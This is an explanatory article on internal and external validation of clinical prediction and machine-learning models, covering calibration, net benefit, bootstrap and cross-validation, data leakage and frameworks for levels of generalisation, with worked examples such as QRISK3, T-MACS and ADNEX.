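# Internal and external validation of clinical machine-learning models: levels of generalisation and when each is sufficient

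## What does it mean to validate a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the probability that the patient will develop one within a stated time. The rule may be a short equation with a few inputs or a neural network that takes a whole electrocardiogram as input, and both can go wrong in the same ways. Validating a model means finding out how good its estimates are for patients whose data were not used to build it.

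Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, cite counts of more than 400 clinical prediction models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Doctors routinely use very few of them. One reason is that developers often fail to evaluate a model properly in the kind of patients and clinics it is meant for. A hospital considering a model therefore needs to know which test would show that the model will work for its patients, and most of the literature on validation bears on this question.

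Chest pain accounts for about 6% of emergency department attendances, and hospitals admit many of these patients only to find that nothing is wrong with their hearts. T-MACS (Troponin-only Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes), a British diagnostic model, estimates the probability that a patient with chest pain has an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina. It uses the patient's symptoms, the electrocardiogram and the blood level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The model was fitted by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Patients with a probability below 2% count as "very low risk" and can go home. According to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a protocol for updating the model, that rule marked 40% of patients as fit for immediate discharge.

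QRISK3 is a prognostic model that estimates a person's risk of developing coronary heart disease or having a stroke or transient ischaemic attack in the next ten years. It uses age, ethnicity, deprivation, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a list of illnesses and medicines. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built it from the records of 7.89 million patients in 981 English general practices. These records are its development data, the data used to build a model. Family doctors in England now act on its output. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells them, in its guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), to offer a statin to people whose ten-year score is 10% or more.

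Every model is intended for a target population and a target setting, the place of care where doctors will use it. QRISK3 is intended for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, in primary care. NICE tells doctors not to use any risk tool for people already at high risk, such as those with type 1 diabetes or an inherited lipid disorder, and warns that the tools may underestimate risk in people who are being treated for HIV or have recently stopped smoking.

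A new setting can change what a model's inputs mean, which can be harder to notice than a change of population. T-MACS is meant for the emergency department, but *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay* describes a study in which researchers calculated it from what paramedics had recorded before the patient reached hospital. On the advice of senior paramedics, the crews recorded the electrocardiogram as "normal" or "abnormal", whereas the original item is whether it shows acute ischaemic changes, which are signs that the heart is short of blood. Many electrocardiograms are abnormal for other reasons, so this input had a different meaning even though the equation was the same.

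### Three measures of performance

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients with the outcome than to patients without it. The usual measure is the c statistic. To calculate it, we form every possible pair of one patient with the outcome and one without, then find the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. Suppose two patients with the outcome have predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three patients without it have 40%, 20% and 10%. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, all except 30% against 40%, so the c statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the c statistic is also called the AUC or AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

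*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The c statistic was 0.91, which means that in about 91% of the nearly 200,000 possible pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model gave the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour.

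The c statistic depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the statistic at 0.91 but give a woman almost certain to have cancer a risk below 1%, so validation needs a second measure.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model gives a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the condition. The crudest check is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number expected. The expected number is the sum of all the predicted risks. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, with 434 malignancies observed and roughly 353 expected, so the model underestimated risk on average. A ratio below 1 means overestimation.

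A model with an O:E ratio of exactly 1 can still be miscalibrated, because risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others cancel out. The calibration slope detects one common form of this. To obtain it, the analyst converts each predicted risk into log-odds (the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk) and fits a logistic regression of the observed outcome on the log-odds. The coefficient is the slope. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to the ideal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease from 18 European and American centres that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. If there is no other calibration error, a slope of 0.63 means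 that patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 80%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 20%.

A model can have a good ratio and a good slope and still give wrong predictions at some levels of risk, so statisticians also want to see a calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk. Many studies report none of these. Of the 45 studies in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 systematic review of AI models that predict sepsis and its complications after major abdominal surgery, only nine reported an explicit calibration analysis.

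Neglecting calibration has consequences for patients. The 2019 paper on calibration cites a comparison, in 2 million British patients, of QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, with a rival model based on the American Framingham study. The rival had a slightly higher c statistic (0.776 against 0.771), so anyone choosing by that measure would have picked it, but it overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold then customary for treatment, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 would have selected 110.

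Whether a model leads to better decisions is a third matter, and net benefit is the measure for it. It needs a risk threshold p, the risk at which a doctor would just be willing to act. At that point the expected gain and the expected harm of acting balance. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the condition and H the harm of treating someone who does not, then p × B = (1 − p) × H, and so H/B = p/(1 − p). That ratio is the weight on each false positive:

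Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (patients above the threshold who have the condition), FP the number of false positives (patients above it who do not) and n the total number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the weight to an exchange rate between two currencies. A doctor who would take a biopsy only when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy, so each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. By the same reasoning, the 2% threshold in T-MACS implies that missing an acute coronary syndrome is 49 times worse than a needless admission.

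For ADNEX the decision is between extensive and conservative surgery, and clinicians often recommend a threshold of 10%. At that threshold the model flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 without. Its net benefit was 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44, which is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless surgery. This figure needs to be compared with the net benefit of the options available without a model, which is 434/894 − 460/894 × 1/9, or 0.43, for extensive surgery on all 894 women and 0 for extensive surgery on none. The model's advantage over operating extensively on everybody is about 1.4 cancers found per 100 women, or equivalently about 13 needless extensive operations avoided per 100 women with no additional cancer missed. The c statistic of 0.91 does not show the size of this margin. The margin is narrow because almost half the women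 had cancer and the threshold tolerates many false alarms, so operating extensively on everybody was already a fairly good policy.

Net benefit also reflects poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues give the hypothetical example of dividing every predicted prostate cancer risk by ten. The c statistic does not change, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

### From development to use

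The textbook route for a model has five steps: development, internal validation, external validation, an impact study and routine use. Internal validation estimates how the model would perform in new patients from the population that supplied the development data, after correcting for optimism (the flattering effect of testing a model on the patients it was fitted to). External validation tests the finished model on data from a different source, such as another hospital, another period or another kind of clinic. An impact study examines whether patients fare better when doctors have the model. For example, *Feasibility of the Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes (MACS) decision rule* (Body, Boachie and colleagues, 2017) reports a pilot randomised trial of the rule from which T-MACS descends, aiming to safely reduce unnecessary admissions.

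Regression equations and machine-learning models follow the same route, and some are approved for clinical use. The British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026), for example, announces a system that predicts heart attack risk up to ten years ahead. Most models never get far along the route. In the sepsis review, only 15 of the 45 studies tested their main model in a later period, at an outside centre or through independent investigators. The work doesn't really end once a model is in use. QRISK2's developers recalibrated it every year to the latest version of their database because smoking, body weight and the incidence of heart disease in the population kept changing.

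The names of the five steps don't specify which patients the researchers tested the model on, and that may be what matters most to a hospital. Ranking each step above the one before it, with external validation as the gold standard of a model's credibility, can therefore be misleading.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning and clinical researchers use the word "validation" differently. Machine-learning researchers commonly divide their data into a training set to fit the model, a "validation set" to choose among versions of it (how many layers, how strong a penalty on complexity, when to stop training), and a test set for the final evaluation. Clinical researchers use "validation" for that final evaluation. "Validation data" can therefore mean either data that helped to shape a model or data that had no influence on it.

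The selected model's score on the tuning set tends to overestimate its performance. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each with a true c statistic of 0.80, and measures them all on the same few hundred patients. Some will score above 0.80 by luck, and the developer will keep the highest, but its score will fall back to about 0.80 in the next group of patients. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, insist that internal validation means independently evaluating the selected model, not selecting it.

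Even within clinical research, "validation" is a loose term. Collins and colleagues call it ill defined and complain that it suggests a model has reached some set standard, so readers may wrongly take "validated" as approval for use. Many models that have been through some form of validation perform poorly. The title of the QRISK3 paper uses "validation" in the clinical sense of a final test, which was done on 2.67 million patients from 328 practices that had supplied no development data. But those practices were a random quarter of the same database, all running the same brand of computer system, and Collins and colleagues class any evaluation within the development data source as internal. The specific result from Hippisley-Cox and colleagues is more useful than the word "validated". Among people aged 25 to 84 who were registered with such practices between 1998 and 2015, had no cardiovascular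 disease and took no statins, the model reached a c statistic of 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men.

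## What does internal validation measure, and how is it done well?

Developers rarely have new patients available when they finish a model, so internal validation estimates its performance from the records they used to build it. The simplest approach is to run the finished model on those records and calculate its c statistic and calibration slope. Statisticians call the result the apparent performance, and it is nearly always too good. Fitting a model means choosing the weights that best match the development data, including its chance patterns. Suppose that, in a sample of 200 injured patients, those who arrived on a Tuesday happened to die more often. A model that includes day of arrival will give Tuesday a positive weight, which improves its ranking of these 200 patients but worsens its ranking of others. Fitting chance patterns in this way is called overfitting, and the resulting gap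 between apparent performance and performance in new patients from the same population is called optimism. Optimism grows with the number of weights estimated and shrinks as the number of patients with the outcome (the "events") rises, which is why statisticians often describe a data set by its events per variable.

Calibration measured in the development data can be uninformative. The standard way of fitting a logistic regression makes the calibration slope in those data exactly 1, even when the form of the model is wrong (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026, *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*).

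### The bootstrap correction

Bootstrapping measures optimism by overfitting on purpose, many times over. Collins and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. Build the model on all the development data and calculate its apparent performance.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample. Pick patients at random from the development data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
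3. Build a new model on this sample, using exactly the same procedure as in step 1.
4. Calculate the new model's performance in the bootstrap sample and in the original data, and subtract the second figure from the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the differences. The average is the estimated optimism.
6. Subtract it from the apparent performance in step 1.

The idea is that a bootstrap sample relates to the original data roughly as the original data relate to the population. The models from step 3 only measure optimism, and doctors would still use the model from step 1. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 repetitions, although earlier work found that 200 could be enough.

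Hughes, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Preseason Screening for Injury Prediction*, used the method at Manchester United, where players have a compulsory medical examination before each season. They aimed to predict which outfield players would suffer a non-contact muscle injury of the lower body in the coming season. The data covered 317 player-seasons, 138 of which included such an injury. The researchers started with ten candidate predictors, including age, jumping power and differences in flexibility between the legs. Stepwise selection kept only age and the number of muscle injuries in the previous three years. The resulting model had an apparent c statistic of 0.641 and, inevitably, a slope of 1.

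They then drew 200 bootstrap samples and repeated the whole procedure in each, including filling in missing values and selecting from the full list of candidates. On average, the c statistic of a bootstrap model was 0.052 higher in its own sample than in the original data. Subtracting this from 0.641 leaves 0.589. Because chance alone gives 0.5, the correction removed more than a third of the model's apparent advantage. The slope fell to 0.718.

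Shrinkage also uses the corrected slope to partly repair the model. Hughes and colleagues multiplied both weights by 0.718 and re-estimated the intercept, which pulls extreme predictions towards the average. This lowers the predicted risk for a 30-year-old with three recent injuries from 70% to 63%, and raises the risk for an 18-year-old with none from 32% to 35%. But shrinkage cannot improve the ranking of players, and the researchers did not recommend using the model or validating it externally.

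### Cross-validation, and where the bootstrap fails

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the patients into k equal groups, usually five or ten. With 1,000 patients and ten groups, the analyst builds a temporary model on 900 patients, tests it on the remaining 100, and repeats this until each group has served once as the test. The average of the ten results is the performance estimate for the final model, which the analyst builds on all 1,000 patients. The estimate depends somewhat on how the patients are grouped, so it is better to repeat the whole process with new groupings. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, estimates that ten-fold cross-validation needs about 100 repeats to equal the bootstrap.

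In cross-validation, unlike the bootstrap correction, no patient's data are used to fit the model that predicts that patient's outcome. The chance that a given patient is missing from a bootstrap sample of n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 36.8% when n is large. A bootstrap model tested on the original data has therefore already been fitted to, on average, about 63.2% of the patients. This matters little for a regression with a few weights, which cannot memorise individual patients, but it matters more for a flexible machine-learning model, which can.

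Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*. They built a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using over a hundred predictors and 9.6 million visits, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. The c statistic was 0.878 with bootstrap correction and 0.832 with five-fold cross-validation. On 3.75 million visits from later years it was 0.811, much closer to the cross-validation estimate. They attribute the bootstrap's error to the 63.2% overlap between bootstrap samples and the original data, though their study could not separate the effects of the method, the rarity of suicide and the size of the data. The study covers one data set and one type of model, but the suspected mechanism would apply to any model that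 can memorise patients, and cross-validation looks safer for such models.

### Why methodologists advise against a random split

Many developers instead set aside a random 20% or 30% of the patients, build the model on the rest and test it once on the held-back patients. This looks rigorous, and authors often call the held-back patients "independent", although they come from the same source as the others.

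Collins and colleagues examined what is lost by splitting a dataset, using data from CRASH-2, a trial in 20,207 trauma patients with serious bleeding, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. Their model predicted death from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten pure noise variables, added to encourage overfitting. For each of seven sample sizes between 200 and 10,000, they drew 500 random samples from the trial. In every sample they calculated the apparent c statistic, the bootstrap-corrected c statistic, and the c statistic from a split that used 70% of patients to build the model and 30% to test it. They compared these with 0.815, the c statistic of a model built on all the patients. The table shows the average for four of the sample sizes, with the standard deviation across the 500 samples in brackets.

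| Patients | Apparent | Bootstrap-corrected | Test part of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.861 (0.037) | 0.786 (0.050) | 0.745 (0.096) |
| 500 | 0.833 (0.024) | 0.797 (0.029) | 0.783 (0.056) |
| 1,000 | 0.824 (0.018) | 0.804 (0.020) | 0.799 (0.039) |
| 10,000 | 0.816 (0.005) | 0.814 (0.005) | 0.812 (0.011) |

With 200 patients, the test set has 60 people and about nine deaths. Its c statistic is low on average, because the developer built the model on only 140 patients, and it varies so much that 0.65 or 0.84 would not be unusual. With 10,000 patients, all three columns agree, so the developer learns nothing from the split beyond what the apparent performance already showed.

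Using 0.815 as the reference makes the bootstrap look slightly more accurate than it is. A model built on 200 patients is worse than one built on 20,207, so its true c statistic must be below 0.815. Collins and colleagues also tested their small-sample models on a later head injury trial, CRASH-3, where models built on 200 patients averaged 0.739 and models built on 10,000 averaged 0.800. If the gap was similar in CRASH-2, the true c statistic of the 200-patient models there was about 0.75, which is closer to the split's average estimate than to the bootstrap's. The main arguments against splitting a small sample are therefore that the estimates have twice the spread of the bootstrap's and that the resulting model is poorer.

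Older studies also found that the bootstrap estimates performance better than splitting the sample. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*, drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from a large heart attack trial and compared each method's estimates with performance in the remaining patients. Split samples gave pessimistic and highly variable estimates, while the bootstrap gave stable ones with little bias. Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, repeated the comparison in patients with heart failure. Holding back some of the patients worsened the estimate as much as never collecting their data. Even the uncorrected apparent performance had a smaller average squared error than the split-sample estimate. With about 20 or more events per variable, the bootstrap was almost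 as good as a very large independent sample.

Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, gives the extreme example of a leukaemia study that tested its model on ten patients, three of whom relapsed. The model perfectly separated those three from the other seven. In Steyerberg's simulation of 100,000 such tests, a model with a true c statistic of 0.8 scored a perfect 1 in 15% of them and worse than chance in 5%. With 100 events, 95% of the same model's scores fell between 0.75 and 0.85, and with 500 events between 0.78 and 0.82. Steyerberg treats 100 events as the minimum for a meaningful test.

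For very large samples, Steyerberg mentions the family of scores that includes QRISK3, whose developers hold back hundreds of general practices. With more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, optimism is negligible, so the split is wasteful but harmless. The suicide data support this: a model built on half of the development patients did as well in later years (0.814) as the model built on all of them (0.811). Steyerberg would prefer that these developers study how performance varies between practices.

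Splitting can also be abused. Harrell describes researchers who dislike the test result, split the data again, and don't report the earlier attempts. Collins and colleagues liken this to P-hacking, which is reanalysing data until a result is statistically significant. Even when done honestly, a split tests only one of the models that the model-building procedure can produce, and another split might have led to different predictors. It is sensible to then rebuild the model on all the data, but the rebuilt model is left untested. Harrell sees one advantage in splitting, which applies when another researcher keeps the test data.

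Collins and colleagues make an exception for models that need too much computation to refit repeatedly. If a neural network takes a week to train, 500 bootstrap repetitions would take nearly ten years on the same machine. A single split may then be the only practical choice. The same may be true when data-protection rules prevent two databases from being combined. In both situations, they want the development and test sets to be very large and the data to be split only once.

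### Repeating every step

Before the final fit, a developer usually uses the data to make many choices, such as which inputs to keep, how to fill in missing values, how many trees to grow and how strongly to penalise complexity. Each choice can overfit, so the resampling must repeat all of them, as Hughes and colleagues did with their ten candidates. If they had bootstrapped only the final two-predictor model, the estimate would not have included the optimism that came from picking those two predictors.

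*Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, a reanalysis of 465 records, tested how well microRNAs (short RNA molecules) in urine predict the result of a prostate biopsy. It used nested cross-validation, in which the analyst selects inputs and settings afresh within each training part, before testing the model on the held-out group. The average c statistic was 0.707. Selecting the microRNAs once on all the records, and cross-validating only afterwards, raised the c statistic by about 0.041. A reader could not detect this inflation from the published figure. Changing only the random grouping moved the nested result between 0.681 and 0.726, which is a reason to distrust a single round of cross-validation.

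### Leakage

Selecting inputs on the full data is a form of leakage, where a model is tested using information it would not have when making a prediction for a new patient. Including the same patient in both the training and test data causes larger errors in the performance estimate.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows how a random split can inflate a model's measured performance. The study tested a classifier that detects major depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), each divided into many short segments. The c statistic was 0.9996 when the analysts split segments randomly between training and test data, and 0.939 when they kept each person's segments together. They then trained a classifier only to recognise individuals, without any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it named. This separated depressed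 from healthy people perfectly. The random split had let the original classifier score well by recognising people, although some real signal of depression probably remains.

Splitting related samples between training and test data can greatly inflate measured performance. *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* analyses 1,007 attempts to grow pieces of patients' bowel tumours in mice, with several attempts from some tumours. Splitting by attempt gave a c statistic of about 0.69, but keeping all attempts from the same tumour on one side of the split gave about 0.55, barely better than chance. In the same data, selecting features and filling in missing values on the full data set added less than 0.01 to the c statistic.

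Leakage can also make a developer prefer the wrong method. Developers of models that forecast sepsis in intensive care often fill gaps in the data by carrying a patient's last measurement forward. In Hendel (2026), *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, this step seemed to improve the c statistic by 0.163 when each patient's hours were spread over training and test data, but by only 0.046 when no patient appeared in both. Carrying values forward makes one patient's hours look more alike, so the patient is easier to recognise.

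The other common leak comes from inputs that hospitals record after the event. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, document it in MIMIC, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital that thousands of studies have used. Hospitals finalise the diagnostic codes for a stay only after discharge. The researchers trained three models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone and tested them on later admissions, excluding patients who also appeared in the training data. The c statistics were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. Among the codes with the largest weights were cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care". One model also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because doctors document such a minor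 injury only when the patient is in no great danger.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same hospital stay, 37 used the codes from that stay as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it. Their experiment does not show how much of each published result was spurious. *LeakBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents commit such errors, cites one mortality model whose area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.242 to 0.444 when its developers added the leaking variables. This score rewards finding the deaths with few false alarms.

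Careful teams make this mistake too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the same intensive-care model used total length of stay as an input, which isn't known until the patient leaves. The developers removed that input and replaced all their results.

Neither bootstrapping nor cross-validation can detect an input recorded too late for use in prediction, because the brain-death code is present in every group of patients. An external test on another hospital's archive would also miss it if that hospital assigns codes the same way. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only data already stored in the hospital's computer by then. A "present on admission" flag on a diagnosis isn't enough, because coders add it after assigning the codes.

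### What the corrected figure refers to

A corrected c statistic of 0.80 could describe the particular model a developer has built, or the average model that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size. A hospital about to use the model cares about the first, whereas Harrell, and Collins and colleagues, present the bootstrap as a test of the procedure. The same corrected estimate is commonly used for both, but Takano and colleagues show that its uncertainty differs. Two established methods for calculating its confidence interval capture the uncertainty for the average model. For calibration, these intervals are too narrow because the model and the data used to test it shift together from one bootstrap sample to the next, and the two effects cancel. In simulations, they contained the true value far less often than they should, even in larger samples. Takano and colleagues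 propose intervals for the particular model instead.

With a suitable method and no leakage, internal validation gives a fair estimate of performance in patients like those in the development data, measured and treated in the same way. A bad result is enough to stop a model, as it was in Manchester. The relevance of a good result depends on the data, and Collins and colleagues accept that an immediate external validation may be unnecessary when those data are large and represent the intended patients well. Resampling cannot reveal that the records came from the wrong clinics or that the population is about to change. In the suicide study, the suicide rate fell from 24 per 100,000 visits in the development years to 19 in the later ones. Among the tenth of visits with the highest predicted risk, the proportion followed by a suicide was about a quarter lower than cross-validation had estimated.

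## What kinds of generalisation are there?

Doctors mostly use a model on patients who differ in some way from those in the development data, if only because they fall ill later. *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* (Justice, Covinsky and Berlin, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation, and many later writers have kept its terms. A model is reproducible if it performs well in new patients from the same population, and transportable if it performs well in a different but related population. Bootstrapping and cross-validation, which resample the development data, can test reproducibility, but testing transportability requires data from the other population.

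Justice and colleagues also classified transportability by what has changed. They listed five kinds, according to the reference site Medical Algorithms. Historical transportability concerns another period, and geographic transportability another place. Methodologic transportability concerns other ways of collecting the data, such as a different laboratory test for the same protein. Spectrum transportability concerns patients who are more or less severely ill. The last kind concerns the length of follow-up. For example, a model built to predict death within 30 days of an operation may do badly at predicting death within five years, even in the same hospital.

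"Assessing the Generalizability of Prognostic Information" (Justice et al., 1999) grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 5. Internal validation is level 0. A model reaches level 1 when its developers test it on later patients, level 2 when independent investigators test it, and level 3 when the test covers several sites. Level 4 requires several independent validations, and level 5 requires that those validations vary in length of follow-up.

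*Risk of bias in prognostic models of hospital-induced delirium for medical-surgical units*, a systematic review, applies these levels to models that predict acute confusion in hospital patients. It found five models tested at level 1, 16 at level 2 and none higher. One of the level 2 models, a regression model built on medical patients, had a c statistic of 0.86 in its development data and 0.78 in the developers' own later patients, but only 0.56 when other researchers tested it in a Dutch university hospital. The Dutch sample contained just 25 patients with delirium, so the last figure could be off by about 0.12 in either direction, which would still leave it well below 0.78. The Dutch patients were also having surgery. Because the investigators, the hospital and the kind of patient had all changed, a reader cannot tell from the level 2 rating which change mattered.

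Altman and Royston (2000), in *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model?*, distinguished statistical validity, whether predictions agree with outcomes, from clinical validity, whether the model performs well enough for its purpose. A somewhat miscalibrated model can still help doctors. They also described three kinds of validation, which Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009) restate in *Prognosis and prognostic research*. Internal validation reuses the development data, temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the same centre or centres, and external validation tests it on similar patients in a different centre. They place temporal validation between the other two because the patients are new but the clinic, its staff and its laboratory are mostly the same.

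### Temporal, geographical and domain validation

*Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) reviews this literature and distinguishes three kinds of external validity. It describes how to test each kind and who needs the result.

Temporal validation tests a model on data from the setting where it was developed, but from a later period. In the simplest design, the analyst fits the model on the earlier years and tests it on the later ones. In a "waterfall" design, the analyst repeats this several times, extending the development period each time. Clinicians and administrators need this result when their hospital plans to use the model on its own future patients.

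Geographical validation tests a model on data from a place not used in its development. Developers with data from many places can leave out each place in turn, develop the model on the rest and test it on the one left out (internal-external cross-validation). Clinicians at a new hospital need this evidence for their own site, while manufacturers, insurers and governing bodies may want it for many sites. De Hond and colleagues suggest adapting the model locally where it performs poorly.

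Domain validation tests the model in a different clinical context. The new context may differ in medical background (a model of 30-day mortality for emergency patients, tested on surgical patients), setting (a model of falls in hospital, tested in a nursing home) or demography (a model for adults, tested on children). If the model fails, the relationships between inputs and outcome may differ between the domains, and each domain may need its own model. Some models, such as one for prostate biopsy, don't need this test because nobody will use them outside their own domain.

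The three schemes overlap as follows.

| What differs from the development data | Justice, Covinsky and Berlin | Altman and Royston | De Hond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which patients were sampled | Reproducibility | Internal validation | Internal validation |
| Period | Historical transportability | Temporal validation | Temporal validation |
| Place | Geographic transportability | External validation | Geographical validation |
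| Clinical context | No separate name | No separate name | Domain validation |
| Way of collecting data | Methodologic transportability | No separate name | No separate name |
| Severity of disease | Spectrum transportability | No separate name | No separate name |
| Length of follow-up | Follow-up transportability | No separate name | No separate name |

Both shorter schemes leave out how the data were collected. When researchers calculated T-MACS from ambulance records, the domain changed from the emergency department to the ambulance, and the meaning of the electrocardiogram item changed too. A reader who knew only that this was a domain validation might attribute an error to differences between patients when it came from the data collection form.

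The published examples that de Hond and colleagues collected show that temporal validation can cover different lengths of time. Researchers developed the 4C Mortality Score, which predicts death in patients admitted with covid-19, on patients recruited at 260 British hospitals between 6 February and 20 May 2020, and validated it on patients recruited between 21 May and 29 June. A Dutch model that predicts readmission or death after intensive care was developed on patients from 2004 to March 2016 and validated on patients from March 2016 to 2019. Medical practice and the patient population had about three years to change during the second validation period, compared with less than six weeks during the first.

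Studies can also mix these kinds of generalisation. The 4C score had geographical validations in Canada and Japan, but the Japanese study included only patients with cardiovascular disease or risk factors for it, so the clinical population changed along with the country. Altman and colleagues describe a model that predicts when breathing support through a mask will fail. The model had a c statistic of 0.88 in the 1,033 patients from 14 hospital units used to develop it, and 0.83 when it was then tested on 145 patients in three units. It is unclear whether the three units were among the original 14, so the test could have been temporal or geographical.

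Authors also use the terms differently. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review for cancer doctors, lists temporal validation, geographical validation and "transportability assessment" as three types, but Justice and colleagues count the first two as forms of transportability. In *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, a British study, analysts refitted their models without one of seven regions and tested them on that region, then did the same with the last 28 days of data. They called both tests "internal validation" because the records came from a single database, whereas De Hond and colleagues would call the regional test geographical. Readers therefore have to check which patients were in the test data rather than rely on the name.

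### Do the levels form a ladder?

Many methodologists rank these tests. Altman and colleagues call internal, temporal and external validation "increasingly stringent". Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, hold that a test is stronger the more the new patients differ from the original ones. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, classes temporal validation as a weak form. Researchers who report a temporal validation often acknowledge this as a limitation. For example, *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model* (2026) tested a growth model from one referral centre on that centre's next four years of patients, and called geographical and domain studies the next step in "the validation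 hierarchy".

A higher level of generalisation is not always harder to pass than the one below it, and passing it does not always make the lower levels unnecessary. There is still a good argument for ranking a test at a second hospital above a later test at the same hospital. A second hospital may differ from the first in its patients, equipment, staff and recording habits, whereas the same hospital a year later usually differs less. A model that survives many differences at once seems more likely to survive the next one.

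Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, in effect tested the first assumption with a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. They built the model on 1,295 patients in primary care, where its c statistic was 0.79, and tested it on three other groups. Group 1 was so similar to the development patients that a statistical model could hardly distinguish them. Group 2 also came from primary care but had a different mix of patients, and group 3 came from hospitals (secondary care). The fourth column of the table, calculated from their results, compares the observed odds of thrombosis with the odds the model predicted, so a value below 1 means the model overestimated risk.

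| Group | Patients | c statistic | Observed odds ÷ predicted odds | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary care, very similar patients) | 791 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 2 (primary care, different patients) | 1,028 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 3 (secondary care) | 1,756 | 0.85 | 1.90 | 1.12 |

Discrimination, measured by the c statistic, improved as the test patients became less similar to the development patients, because the risks of the patients in groups 2 and 3 were more spread out and therefore easier to rank. Calibration was best in group 2 and about equally bad in groups 1 and 3, in opposite directions. This is one model for one disease, but it shows that testing on less similar patients isn't always a harder test.

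The second assumption fails because performance over time and performance across places are separate matters. For example, a covid-19 mortality model built in one country in the spring of 2020 might have performed well in another country during the same weeks, which is usually ranked as the harder test. A year later, vaccination and better treatment had changed who was admitted and how many of them died, so the model could have failed even in the hospital where it was built. A geographical test on data from the same months could not have detected this. Conversely, a model can remain accurate for years where it was built and fail as soon as it is used elsewhere.

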